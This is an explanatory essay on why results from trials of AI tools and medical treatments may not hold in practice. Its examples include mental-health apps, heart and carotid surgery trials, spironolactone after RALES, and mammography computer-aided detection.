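# Why results from trials of AI tools may not hold for the people who use them in practice

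## What a trial measures, and in whom

Researchers test an AI tool on people who agreed to be in a study, and after release other people use it. External validity is the degree to which the study's result holds for those other people, and for settings, versions of the tool and outcomes that the study did not include. A result can be correct for the participants and still be far too high, or too low, for later users. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with drugs, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI unchanged.

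An Australian website called myCompass is a clear example of how differently trial participants and the public can use the same tool, although it contained no AI. It offered self-guided exercises for mild to moderate depression, anxiety and stress. In 2011 and 2012, some people joined a randomised trial of the site after answering a Facebook post or a notice on a volunteer register. They had to be between 18 and 75, own an internet-enabled phone, have a computer with email, and have symptoms that were neither minimal nor severe. They could also contact the research staff. Others found the site on their own and registered with an email address and a phone number. The home page advised both groups to complete at least two modules and record their mood every day. *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) compared how 231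 trial participants and 8,391 members of the public used the site in their first 49 days. The trial participants logged in 11.3 times on average and the public 3.9 times. The trial average includes 73 participants who never registered on the site and were counted as zeros. Those who did register logged in about 16 times on average.

### What random assignment secures

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool to some participants at random. The others form the control group and get usual care, a place on a waiting list or some other program. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental-health researchers, explains the logic with eight imaginary patients. Each has two possible outcomes some weeks later, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient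 experiences only one of the outcomes. A trial can, however, estimate the average difference across the patients. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, apart from chance differences, in severity, motivation, income and other characteristics, whether or not anyone measured them. The control group then shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the tool.

A trial measures a tool's effect relative to what the control group received. The *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* assigned 210 adults either to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, or to a waiting list. It therefore measured the chatbot's benefit over waiting, and did not compare the chatbot with a therapist or a free app.

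Not everyone uses the tool they are assigned, so trialists usually analyse by intention to treat, comparing everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to the control, whatever each person then did. Excluding people who never opened the tool would bias the comparison, because they probably differ from the rest (less motivated, perhaps, or already recovering) and researchers can't identify the people in the control arm who wouldn't have opened it either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to report the effect of being assigned an AI tool separately from the effect among people who actually used it.

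The effect of being assigned a program can differ greatly from the effect of using it. In the myCompass trial, 32% of those assigned to the program never registered. Suppose, for illustration, that the program improved symptoms by 6 points in everyone who registered and did nothing for the others. The intention-to-treat effect would be 68% of 6, or about 4.1 points. An intention-to-treat result therefore depends on the rate of use in the trial, which may be quite different from the rate after release.

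If the comparison between its arms is fair, a trial has internal validity, meaning that its result is true of the people who took part. Randomisation does not guarantee this, because if struggling participants quit one arm more often than the other, the arms are no longer comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists problems specific to AI trials, including that control participants can use a chatbot on their own and that a developer can update the model halfway through the study.

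Random assignment does not ensure external validity, because it divides only the people who are already in the study. To estimate an effect in a whole population, researchers would have to draw their participants from it at random. As *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* points out, that is virtually impossible in a clinic, where patients arrive over time and have to meet entry criteria. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, describe an ideal study that randomly selects people from the target population and randomly assigns the treatment, but they add that this is usually infeasible.

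*Randomised trials in context* describes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's strict conclusion that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of its participants, but that the claim that it will help anyone elsewhere needs further evidence. Sometimes that evidence is easy to find. In *How to assess the external validity of therapeutic trials*, Dekkers, von Elm and colleagues give the example of the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who studied smoking and lung cancer in British doctors. The results could be applied to statisticians without a new study, because there was no reason to think that smoke affects their lungs differently. Such evidence is harder to find for many AI tools, because whether someone still opens an app in the third week, or acts on an alarm at the end of a shift, depends on many things that differ between people and workplaces.

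Researchers distinguish *efficacy*, the effect under trial conditions, from *effectiveness*, the effect under ordinary conditions of use. Some trials aim to measure effectiveness directly, notably pragmatic trials, which run in ordinary practice with few exclusions and little extra supervision. *Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Intervention* reports a Swedish trial of a digital health program for students, which recruited by open invitation through the channels that student health centres normally use. The paper argues that the trial measured effectiveness because later users should resemble the participants. That is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction about who the later users will be.

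### Two funnels

The target population is the people a decision is about, in this case those who will use the tool or be treated with its help. The trial sample is the people left in the study after recruitment, screening, consent and dropout. Each of these steps can change the mix of people in the sample.

People first have to hear of the study and want to join. The Therabot team advertised on Meta's platforms, which misses anyone who does not use them. *A Personalised and Gamified Digital Decision Aid for Colorectal Cancer Screening* recruited through an invitation letter with a QR code. The 248 people who enrolled were highly educated, comfortable with digital tools, and already regularly attended cancer screening. A decision aid can change little for such people, so a disappointing result would not have shown much about its effect on people who are less educated and less willing to be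 screened.

Entry criteria then remove many of the volunteers. Dekkers and colleagues cite a study in which only 4–6% of asthma patients in routine care would have qualified for asthma trials. Trials of AI devices also exclude people. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the cardiovascular trials in its sample excluded pregnant women, and that trials in several specialties often excluded people who do not speak English. Hospitals may well use the devices on both groups afterwards.

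Some people who qualify for a trial refuse to take part. Seale, Gebski and Keech (2004), in *Generalising the results of trials to clinical practice*, describe a study of jaw-joint disorders in which 60 patients took part and 18 declined, and those who declined reported more pain. Before some trials start, everyone gets the treatment during a run-in period, and the researchers drop those who do not comply or who have side effects. People also leave during trials. Only 18 of the 248 participants in the colorectal study completed the questionnaire at three months, so any statement about lasting effects is guesswork. Seale and colleagues recommend keeping a log of everyone screened, including why any of them did not enter the trial. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the missing people differ from the rest.

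After a tool is released, a second selection process begins, this time unsupervised. Only some people find the tool and adopt it, and those who do choose what to use it for and when to stop. A hospital tool also depends on managers buying it and staff paying attention to it. When people make these choices for themselves, researchers call it self-selection. Self-selection affects trials too, but a trial also encourages participants to keep using the tool. Therabot's users received a prompt every day for the first four weeks, whereas people who install an app on their own have no research team encouraging them to continue. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot over eight weeks, which it equates with about eight therapy sessions.

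The myCompass logs show much heavier use in the trial than among the public. Among trial participants who registered, 28% were frequent users, with about 36 logins each in seven weeks. Among the public, 8.5% were steady users, with about 22 logins each. The other 91.5% logged in about twice, and hardly any of them finished a module. There was a similar gap for MoodGYM, an older Australian website that teaches cognitive behaviour therapy. *A Comparison of Changes in Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (Christensen, Griffiths and colleagues, 2004) reports that 66.5% of its trial participants completed at least two of the depression questionnaires spread through the course, against 15.6% of 19,607 public registrants. *Beyond the Trial* (Fleming, Bavin and colleagues, 2018), a review of digital self-help for depression and anxiety, notes that reports on its use outside research are scarce.

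### What can change besides the people

Degtiar and Rose group the differences between a study and its target population into subject characteristics, setting, treatment and outcomes. When the treatment is software, it helps to separate the version of the tool from the way people use it.

Setting covers the place and its resources. Dekkers and colleagues give the example of an operation that works in a hospital with an experienced neurosurgeon but may not work in a hospital without one. They reserve the term *external validity* for differences between patients and use *applicability* for differences between settings, but writers on AI mostly use *external validity* for both.

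The version tested matters more for AI than for drugs, because a drug's molecule stays the same, while a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a trial run with GPT-4, whose results may not hold for later models. An old trial can overstate or understate the benefit of using a newer model, and it can understate it when the newer model is better.

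Trials can differ from practice in how often people use the tool, for which tasks, and with what instructions. Participants in an experiment often get short, well-defined problems and a carefully configured system, whereas people at work have open-ended projects that run for days and use the product's default settings. Researchers can also measure different outcomes, or measure them at different times. An hour-long experiment may show that people finish a task faster with AI, but it cannot show whether they lose the skill over the following year.

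These distinctions matter because most statistical methods for applying a trial's result to a new population, including reweighting, correct only for differences between the people in the trial and the people in that population. As Degtiar and Rose explain, these methods assume there are no other differences.

### The average effect is a mixture

A trial usually reports one average effect. Behind it stand groups of people whom the tool helps to different degrees, and the average depends on how many of each there are:

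average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

Suppose a mental-health app improves a symptom score by 6 points in persistent users and by 1 point in casual ones. If 80% of a trial's participants are persistent, the average improvement in the trial is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0 points. If only 20% of users are persistent after release, the average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 points. Suppose the trial also excluded some people, such as those in an acute crisis. If they make up 10% of real users and get worse by 4 points, the average falls to 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points.

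| | Persistent users (gain 6) | Casual users (gain 1) | Excluded group (lose 4) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 20% | – | 5.0 |
| Release, same two groups | 20% | 80% | – | 2.0 |
| Release, with the excluded group | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.5 |

The app helps a persistent user as much in the last row as in the first. The trial was sound, and its figure of 5.0 was correct for its participants.

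Anyone who knows the share of persistent users in the target population can predict the fall from 5.0 to 2.0 from the trial's own data. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) write the effect in the target population as a baseline plus, for each relevant characteristic, an increment multiplied by that characteristic's average in the population. For the app this is 1 + 5p, where p is the share of persistent users. The further fall to 1.5 cannot be predicted from the trial's data, because no participant belonged to the excluded group and so no analysis could have produced the figure of minus 4. Nguyen and colleagues state the general condition that the trial has to cover the range of characteristics that occur in the target population.

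A difference between trial participants and users changes the average effect only if it involves an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of the tool's effect. The public users of myCompass were three years older than the trial participants, but if the program works equally well at 39 and at 42, this gap doesn't change the average effect. A trial can therefore give the right answer even when its participants differ greatly from the public. It can also be far off despite matching the public in age and sex, if it attracted more motivated people and motivation changes the effect. Degtiar and Rose stress that the bias can go in either direction. Suppose a tool improves severely ill patients' scores by 8 points and mildly ill patients' scores by 2. A trial in which only 10% of patients are severely ill will find an average improvement of 2.6 points, while a clinic where half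 are severely ill will see 5.0.

Whether something counts as an effect modifier also depends on how one measures the effect. Suppose a tool halves the number of tumours that doctors miss in every hospital that uses it. In a hospital where doctors miss 10 tumours in 100, it prevents 5 misses, and in one where they miss 2 in 100, it prevents 1. The miss rate without the tool therefore modifies the absolute effect but not the relative effect, which is the same in both hospitals.

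Persistence, the modifier in the example, is hard to study. The formula treats it as a trait people bring to the trial, but in a real trial it depends partly on the reminders. If a reminder turns a casual user into a frequent one, it is unclear whether that person now gains 6 points or still gains 1. The evidence on whether more use helps is mixed. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* reviewed 35 studies, of which 14 linked more use to more improvement. Even in those 14, people may have kept using the intervention because they felt better.

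People who completed more modules on the MoodGYM site improved more, up to four modules. Among those who completed at least two assessments, public users improved about as much as trial participants. Christensen and colleagues took this as a sign that the site works in the community. The result is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the 84% of public users who did not complete two assessments. The public users also had no control group, and some would have recovered anyway, since people tend to look for help when they feel worst.

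### Accuracy is a different question

"Testing" an AI tool can mean two kinds of study. A trial of an effect measures whether people fare better with the tool than without it. A validation study measures how often the tool's output is right; researchers run it on cases whose true answer they know, without having to change anyone's care. Most of what health systems know about medical AI comes from validation studies. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 to registered trials. The main endpoint was accuracy or some other stand-in for health in 28 of those, and an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, in 3. The count of 34 is probably somewhat low, because the team found registrations through links in the agency's summaries and would have missed a trial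 that a hospital ran later on its own initiative.

An accurate tool may not benefit patients, because an alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time and the action works. Accuracy itself may also not hold outside the trial, and checking this takes four measures. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines *sensitivity* as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and *specificity* as the probability that a person without it tests negative. The *positive predictive value* is the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the test ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

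Most AI tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this trade-off with a blood-based measure for prostate cancer. At a threshold of 0.08, the measure had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%; at 0.15, it had 72% and 57%. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, which is useful for comparing models, but a hospital has to work with one threshold.

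Doctors and patients mostly want the positive predictive value, and this depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is tested on 1,000 people, half of them ill, it raises correct alarms for 450 of the 500 ill people and false alarms for 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 90%. Among 1,000 people on a ward where only 2% are ill, the same tool raises correct alarms for 18 of the 20 ill people and false alarms for 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its 116 alarms are correct. The tool distinguishes ill people from healthy ones as well as before, but far more healthy people are there to trigger false alarms.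 Developers often include many ill people in their test sets because rare cases are slow to collect, and a positive predictive value from such a set will not hold on an ordinary ward.

Anyone who knows the local prevalence can correct for it with the formula, but only if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations. Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat both as stable properties of a test, while acknowledging that study design and population can affect them. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that these effects are too common to set aside. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed sensitivity or specificity varying with prevalence. This happens because a test errs mostly on borderline cases, which are more common in some groups of patients than in others. A pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal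 clinic, where women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend, than in the general population, where some women are only a few days pregnant.

One worked example concerns a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. A study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. A family doctor who knows that about 10% of patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection can calculate from these figures that a positive result is right 78% of the time. Another study of the same test, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make a positive result right half the time. A doctor who relied on the first study would have given antibiotics to many people who did not need them, despite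 adjusting correctly for prevalence.

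## Patients in drug and surgery trials compared with patients in practice

Surgeons can prevent some strokes by opening a narrowed carotid artery in the neck and removing the fatty deposit inside it. The operation, carotid endarterectomy, can also cause a stroke or kill the patient, so its value depends on who performs it. A trial called ACAS found that it lowered the five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points in people whose narrowed artery had not yet caused symptoms. *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, 2005) reports that ACAS rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred any whose patients did badly. In the trial, 1.5% of operations led to a stroke or death, compared with 4.3% in eight comparable series of patients who had the operation elsewhere.

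The difference of 2.8 points would cancel more than half of the benefit. Deaths alone were eight times as common outside the trial (1.11% against 0.14%), although the trial's figure is based on one death among 724 patients. The true gap may be wider, because surgeons with poor results have little reason to publish them. Rothwell also notes that the surgeons ACAS rejected probably kept operating.

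Rothwell, a neurologist at Oxford, drew up a checklist of 39 things that can limit a trial's external validity. They cover the setting, the selection of patients and clinicians, the ways a protocol departs from routine care, the outcomes, the length of follow-up and the detection of harm.

A trial's result can depend on how quickly the health system treats patients. The European Carotid Surgery Trial tested endarterectomy in people who had recently had symptoms and who needed the operation soon if it was to prevent a stroke. Patients typically entered the trial more than two months after their last symptoms in the UK, and after three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Rothwell compared centres with a median delay of up to 50 days with slower ones. For severely narrowed arteries, surgery reduced the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side, or of a stroke or death from the operation,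 by 19.9 percentage points in the fast centres and 7.6 in the slow ones. For moderately narrowed arteries, it reduced the risk by 8.3 points in the fast centres and increased it by 5.6 in the slow ones. Both results for moderate narrowing are compatible with no effect, because the groups were small. Even so, a trial run only in Britain could easily have led to different advice about the operation from one run only in Belgium.

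### How patients reach a trial, and what it records

Rothwell thinks that the stages before patients are checked against a trial's entry criteria, which trial reports rarely describe, can matter more than the criteria themselves, where critics usually concentrate. Suppose a hospital clinic tests a new blood-pressure drug. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend hospital clinics. Only one of the clinic's ten doctors takes part in the trial, and that doctor mainly sees young patients whose blood pressure has resisted treatment. These patients are already unusual before anyone applies the entry criteria. Rothwell estimates the losses at each stage from referral to consent. On the most favourable assumptions, a trial enrols 42% of the patients in its area, but trials often consider fewer than 1% of them.

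Run-in periods before randomisation can exclude the patients who do worst on a treatment. Two trials of carvedilol, a heart-failure drug, gave it to all eligible patients before randomisation and then excluded 6% and 9% of them, mostly because their heart failure worsened or they had other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complication rates were much lower after randomisation than during the run-in. A trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, began with 632 patients and randomised only the 215 who had improved on it. Its result applies to people who have already responded to tacrine, but doctors cannot identify these people before first prescribing it.

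The choice of outcome can mislead even when the patients are typical. Fluoride made bones denser in people with osteoporosis, but later trials found that it caused many more fractures. Drugs that reduced abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths. Short follow-up is also common. Of 2,000 schizophrenia trials, only 20% followed patients for more than six months. Harms are easy to miss, and in another review fewer than a third of 192 drug trials reported them adequately.

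Some features of trials make a treatment look worse than it is. Researchers use placebos, conceal who is getting which treatment, and leave out people with strong preferences. This makes the comparison fairer but removes whatever a patient gains from trusting a doctor or getting the treatment they wanted. Rothwell expects trials to understate benefits for this reason, especially benefits that patients report themselves. Too much doubt about trials also harms patients. Every trial of warfarin for a common heart-rhythm disorder found a benefit, but complications were more frequent in ordinary practice, and doctors became reluctant to prescribe it to people over 75, who have the highest risk without treatment.

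Doctors often use a trial's table of ages, diagnoses and risk factors to judge whether its results apply to their patients. In the European carotid trial, 62 patients assigned to surgery never had it because a surgeon or anaesthetist thought they were too frail. Their recorded characteristics were much like the other patients'. Over five years, 52% of them had a stroke or died, compared with 27% of the patients assigned to medical treatment.

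Rothwell used the same patients to imitate a study based on routine records, by comparing people in the surgery group who had the operation with those who did not. Surgery appeared to cut the odds of stroke or death by more than half, and by about two thirds after adjustment for recorded differences. The randomised comparison showed no overall benefit. Rothwell admits that the imitation is contrived, because doctors had withheld surgery from the patients they expected to do badly. But adjusting for recorded differences moved the estimate further from the randomised result, so researchers cannot rely on adjustment to remove this kind of bias.

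### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

The drug spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body get rid of potassium. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reports the RALES trial, which tested the drug in 1,663 people with severe heart failure. Nearly all of them also took an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart drug. The trial stopped early, after patients had been followed for an average of two years, because the benefit was clear. By then, 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group.

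Spironolactone and ACE inhibitors both raise potassium in the blood, and too much of it (hyperkalaemia) can stop the heart. Severe hyperkalaemia was rare in RALES. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of heart-failure treatment, reports 14 severe cases among patients on spironolactone and 10 among those on placebo.

After the results came out, doctors prescribed the drug widely. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked prescriptions to hospital records for 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. It focused on patients who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

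| Per 1,000 of these patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The team estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital (margin of error 27 to 120) than earlier trends would have predicted. Ontario had no control group, so something else could have caused the rise, but the timing makes that unlikely. According to CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a French appraisal of the study for family doctors, all three rates were stable until 1999 and rose within about three months of publication.

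Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but spironolactone could have reduced deaths without the study detecting it. If about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking the drug, and it cut their risk of death by 30% as in RALES, total deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3.5%, which is hard to detect in yearly statistics. The study shows convincingly that harm increased, but it doesn't establish how many lives the drug saved.

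*Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) compared the patients in RALES, a trial of spironolactone, with 9,165 heart-failure patients who had been in Ontario hospitals. The Ontario patients had a mean age of 75, compared with 65 in the trial, and half were women, compared with 27%. RALES had excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0. Of the Ontario patients who went home with a spironolactone prescription, 18% had exceeded that level in hospital, and 23% also went home with potassium supplements.

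RALES also excluded people with a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Only 8% of the Ontario patients were above the trial's limit, but about 70% had at least moderate kidney disease by a measure that accounts for age and sex. Many could therefore have met the trial's kidney criterion and still been at risk. *Some question study results on spironolactone treatment for CHF* describes an earlier letter about RALES from two Belgian geriatricians, whose patients had a mean age of 83. They warned that an old person's kidneys can work poorly even when creatinine looks normal.

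American doctors also prescribed spironolactone to patients who would not have qualified for RALES. *Adoption of spironolactone therapy for older patients with heart failure* (2005) found that these patients received 31% of prescriptions after the trial. Patients with potassium of 5.0 or more were about as likely to get the drug as other patients. Only 24% of the patients who would have qualified received it.

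Doctors in RALES also monitored their patients closely. According to Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of the drug's official label, patients had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, then every three months for the rest of the first year, then every six months. Doctors could halve the dose for patients who did not tolerate it. Outside the trial, testing depended on each doctor and patient remembering it.

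Evidence that monitoring matters comes from Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) studied patients like those in the Ontario analysis and found that use of the drug rose from 20 to 70 per 100 patients between early 1999 and late 2001. Dangerously high potassium readings fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100, and hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed at two or three in each quarter the paper reports. Dividing the region's potassium tests by the number of people taking spironolactone gives about five tests per person every six months, both before and after RALES. RALES required about four tests in the first six months, two in the next six and one every six months after that. Mildly raised readings became more common in Tayside, and Wei and colleagues infer that doctors were catching the problem early.

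The comparison of Tayside, in Scotland, with Ontario could not separate the effect of monitoring from other differences between the two places, and Tayside may not represent Britain. Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues (2017), in *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy*, studied 10,546 British patients who started spironolactone or a similar drug between 2004 and 2014. Only 31% had a blood test within two weeks, and patients who already had high potassium were no more likely to get one. Still, the contrast between Ontario and Tayside suggests that the harm from a drug can depend on the clinic as well as on the patient, which a table of patients' characteristics would not show.

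### How many ordinary patients would qualify

He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, collected 50 studies that had applied trials' entry criteria to ordinary patients with the same disease. Across 305 trials, the median trial would have excluded 77% of these patients. The median was 96% in asthma and 35% in atrial fibrillation. Newer trials were not clearly more inclusive than older ones. The 77% figure is rough. Most studies could check only some of the criteria, which makes the figure too low, but the estimates the reviewers considered least prone to bias averaged only 60%.

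A high exclusion rate does not show whether a trial's results are better or worse than patients in practice would get. In *Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials to Routine Clinical Care in Ulcerative Colitis*, the most common reason patients failed to qualify was that their disease was not active enough. Holder, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease*, applied the criteria of 14 aspirin trials to 570,211 people over 40 without heart disease or stroke. The median trial would have excluded 91% of them, partly because of limits on age and sex. Under the criteria of four trials, people who did not qualify had more heart attacks, strokes and related events than those who did, and under the criteria of the other ten they had fewer.

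Aspirin's main harm is bleeding, and all 14 trials excluded people for reasons related to bleeding. Holder and colleagues therefore think many of the trials overstate aspirin's net benefit, even where the excluded people had a lower risk of heart attack.

Doctors cannot reproduce a trial's sample just by applying its eligibility criteria. *Translating evidence into practice* applied such criteria to ordinary patients and found that those who met them were often less like the trial's participants than the full group was, even in the proportion of men and women. This is partly because doctors and patients make further choices about who enters a trial. Seale and colleagues describe a trial of chemotherapy for breast cancer that was formally open to women with more than 10 affected lymph nodes. These women's doctors sent them for radiotherapy, which the trial did not allow, so fewer than 8% of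 them entered it.

Practical obstacles also contribute to the differences between patients in trials and patients in practice. *Health Care Contact Days and Outcomes in Clinical Trials vs Routine Care* compared 125 lung-cancer patients in trials with 125 who received the same drugs in routine care in Ontario. The trial participants were slightly younger, were less likely to have high blood pressure (36% against 47%) and lived closer to the hospital (an average drive of 39 km against 54 km). Rothwell reports that patients who join trials also tend to differ in education, social class and severity of disease from eligible patients who do not, and that they usually fare better because they had a better outlook to begin with.

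### When trial results do carry over

More reassuringly, Gunn Vist and colleagues found that people treated in randomised trials had mostly the same outcomes as similar people who received similar treatment outside them. They did this work for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It is good evidence that being in a trial, with its extra attention and paperwork, does not by itself make patients do much better or worse.

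The review deliberately compared trial participants with similar patients who received similar treatment, so its findings do not settle what happens to people unlike the participants, or to people who get the drug without the blood tests. The findings are also less reassuring about apps, because app use depends far more on a study's reminders than an operation does.

Relative effects often carry over better than absolute ones. Rothwell thinks, for example, that the benefit of lowering persistently high blood pressure applies to most patients and settings. Pfizer reports that in RALES, a trial of spironolactone, the relative reduction in deaths looked similar in men and women and in every age group except those under 55, though it cautions against reading much into such subgroups. This is some reason to expect spironolactone to help older patients too.

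A drug that reduces the risk of death by the same proportion in all patients can still do more harm than good in some of them. Suppose a drug prevents 30% of deaths from a disease but kills 2 in every 100 patients through a side effect. Among patients with a 40% risk of dying from the disease, it prevents 12 deaths per 100 and causes 2. Among patients with a 5% risk, it prevents 1.5 and still causes 2. If poor monitoring doubles the deaths from the side effect, the drug also does net harm to patients with a 10% risk, preventing 3 deaths per 100 and causing 4. The relative effect can also change. In the carotid trial, delay seems to have reversed the effect for patients with moderately narrowed arteries.

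### Pragmatic trials and what they cost

In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that researchers often design a trial without deciding what it is for. Their example was a drug that patients must take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the tumour more sensitive to it. In one design, the control group also waits 30 days for radiotherapy, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. They called this design *explanatory*, because it isolates what the drug does. In the other, the control group gets radiotherapy at once, as it normally would from a doctor. They called this *pragmatic*, because it shows which of two real options is better. Patients given the drug could do better than the control group in the first design but worse in the second, if the delay does more harm than the drug does good.

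Few trials are wholly explanatory or wholly pragmatic. Researchers can use PRECIS-2, a tool that Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in 2015, to rate their trial's design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) on nine points: eligibility, recruitment, setting, organisation, flexibility in how staff deliver the treatment, flexibility in how closely patients must follow it, follow-up, primary outcome and primary analysis. RALES would score high on its outcome, since death matters to every patient, but low on follow-up because of its fixed schedule of blood tests. *Inclusivity of the target population in orthopaedic surgical randomised trials*, a review, used similar questions and rated 73% of 26 trials as pragmatic for whom they admitted, but only 62% for where they took place.

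Pragmatic trials need many participants. If half of those assigned to a treatment never use it, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect the smaller average effect. A disappointing result is also harder to interpret, because the treatment may have failed or people may not have used it. Pragmatic trials also monitor patients less closely, so they can miss harms that frequent blood tests would have found.

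A pragmatic design does not guarantee external validity either. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, points out that an average over very different hospitals and patients may be hard to apply to any one of them. Even large trials with few exclusions commonly recruit fewer than 10% of the eligible patients in the centres that take part. By contrast, GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, enrolled 90% of the patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason to avoid the drug. The death rate in its control group was 13%, and very few other heart-attack trials of its time had a rate so close to that of ordinary hospitals.

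## Software that reads mammograms: a failure, then a success

A screening mammogram is a set of breast X-rays taken of a woman who has no symptoms. Radiologists check the images for signs of cancer and recall the woman for more tests if something looks suspicious. Only about 5 in every 1,000 screened women have breast cancer, and radiologists miss some tumours. Companies have sold software to help radiologists read mammograms since 1998. The first generation did well in early tests but failed in routine use. The second did well in a large trial, and the largest study of routine use so far had similar results.

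### Marks on suspicious spots

The older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), searched a mammogram for patterns typical of cancer, such as dense masses or clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marked each one. Radiologists had to read the images unaided first, then display the marks, look again at those places and decide whether to recall the woman. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998 after promising studies on collected sets of mammograms.

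In these reader studies, radiologists interpret old mammograms with and without the software, and researchers who know which women had cancer score the answers. Because cancer is rare in ordinary screening, the researchers add extra cancer cases to the set. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, a 2003 study of this kind, used 120 cases. They included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Nineteen radiologists picked out the cancer in 32% of readings without CAD and in 42% with it. With CAD, they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%.

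Other early studies took place in clinics. A radiologist recorded a reading, turned on the marks and immediately recorded a second reading, and researchers counted the cancers that only the second one had caught. The most optimistic estimate, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), was that CAD raised sensitivity by 20%. But this design could hardly have shown CAD causing radiologists to miss cancers, because they had already recorded what they found on their own and the marks could only add to it. In routine use, a radiologist who expects the software to catch small tumours may look less carefully the first time.

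### CAD in ordinary practice

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in routine use. It covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, and the team compared their results before and after.

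Lehman and colleagues later studied 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read about 496,000 of the mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it. Both teams used cancer registries to find out which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

| | Fenton's team, before CAD | Fenton's team, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
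|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
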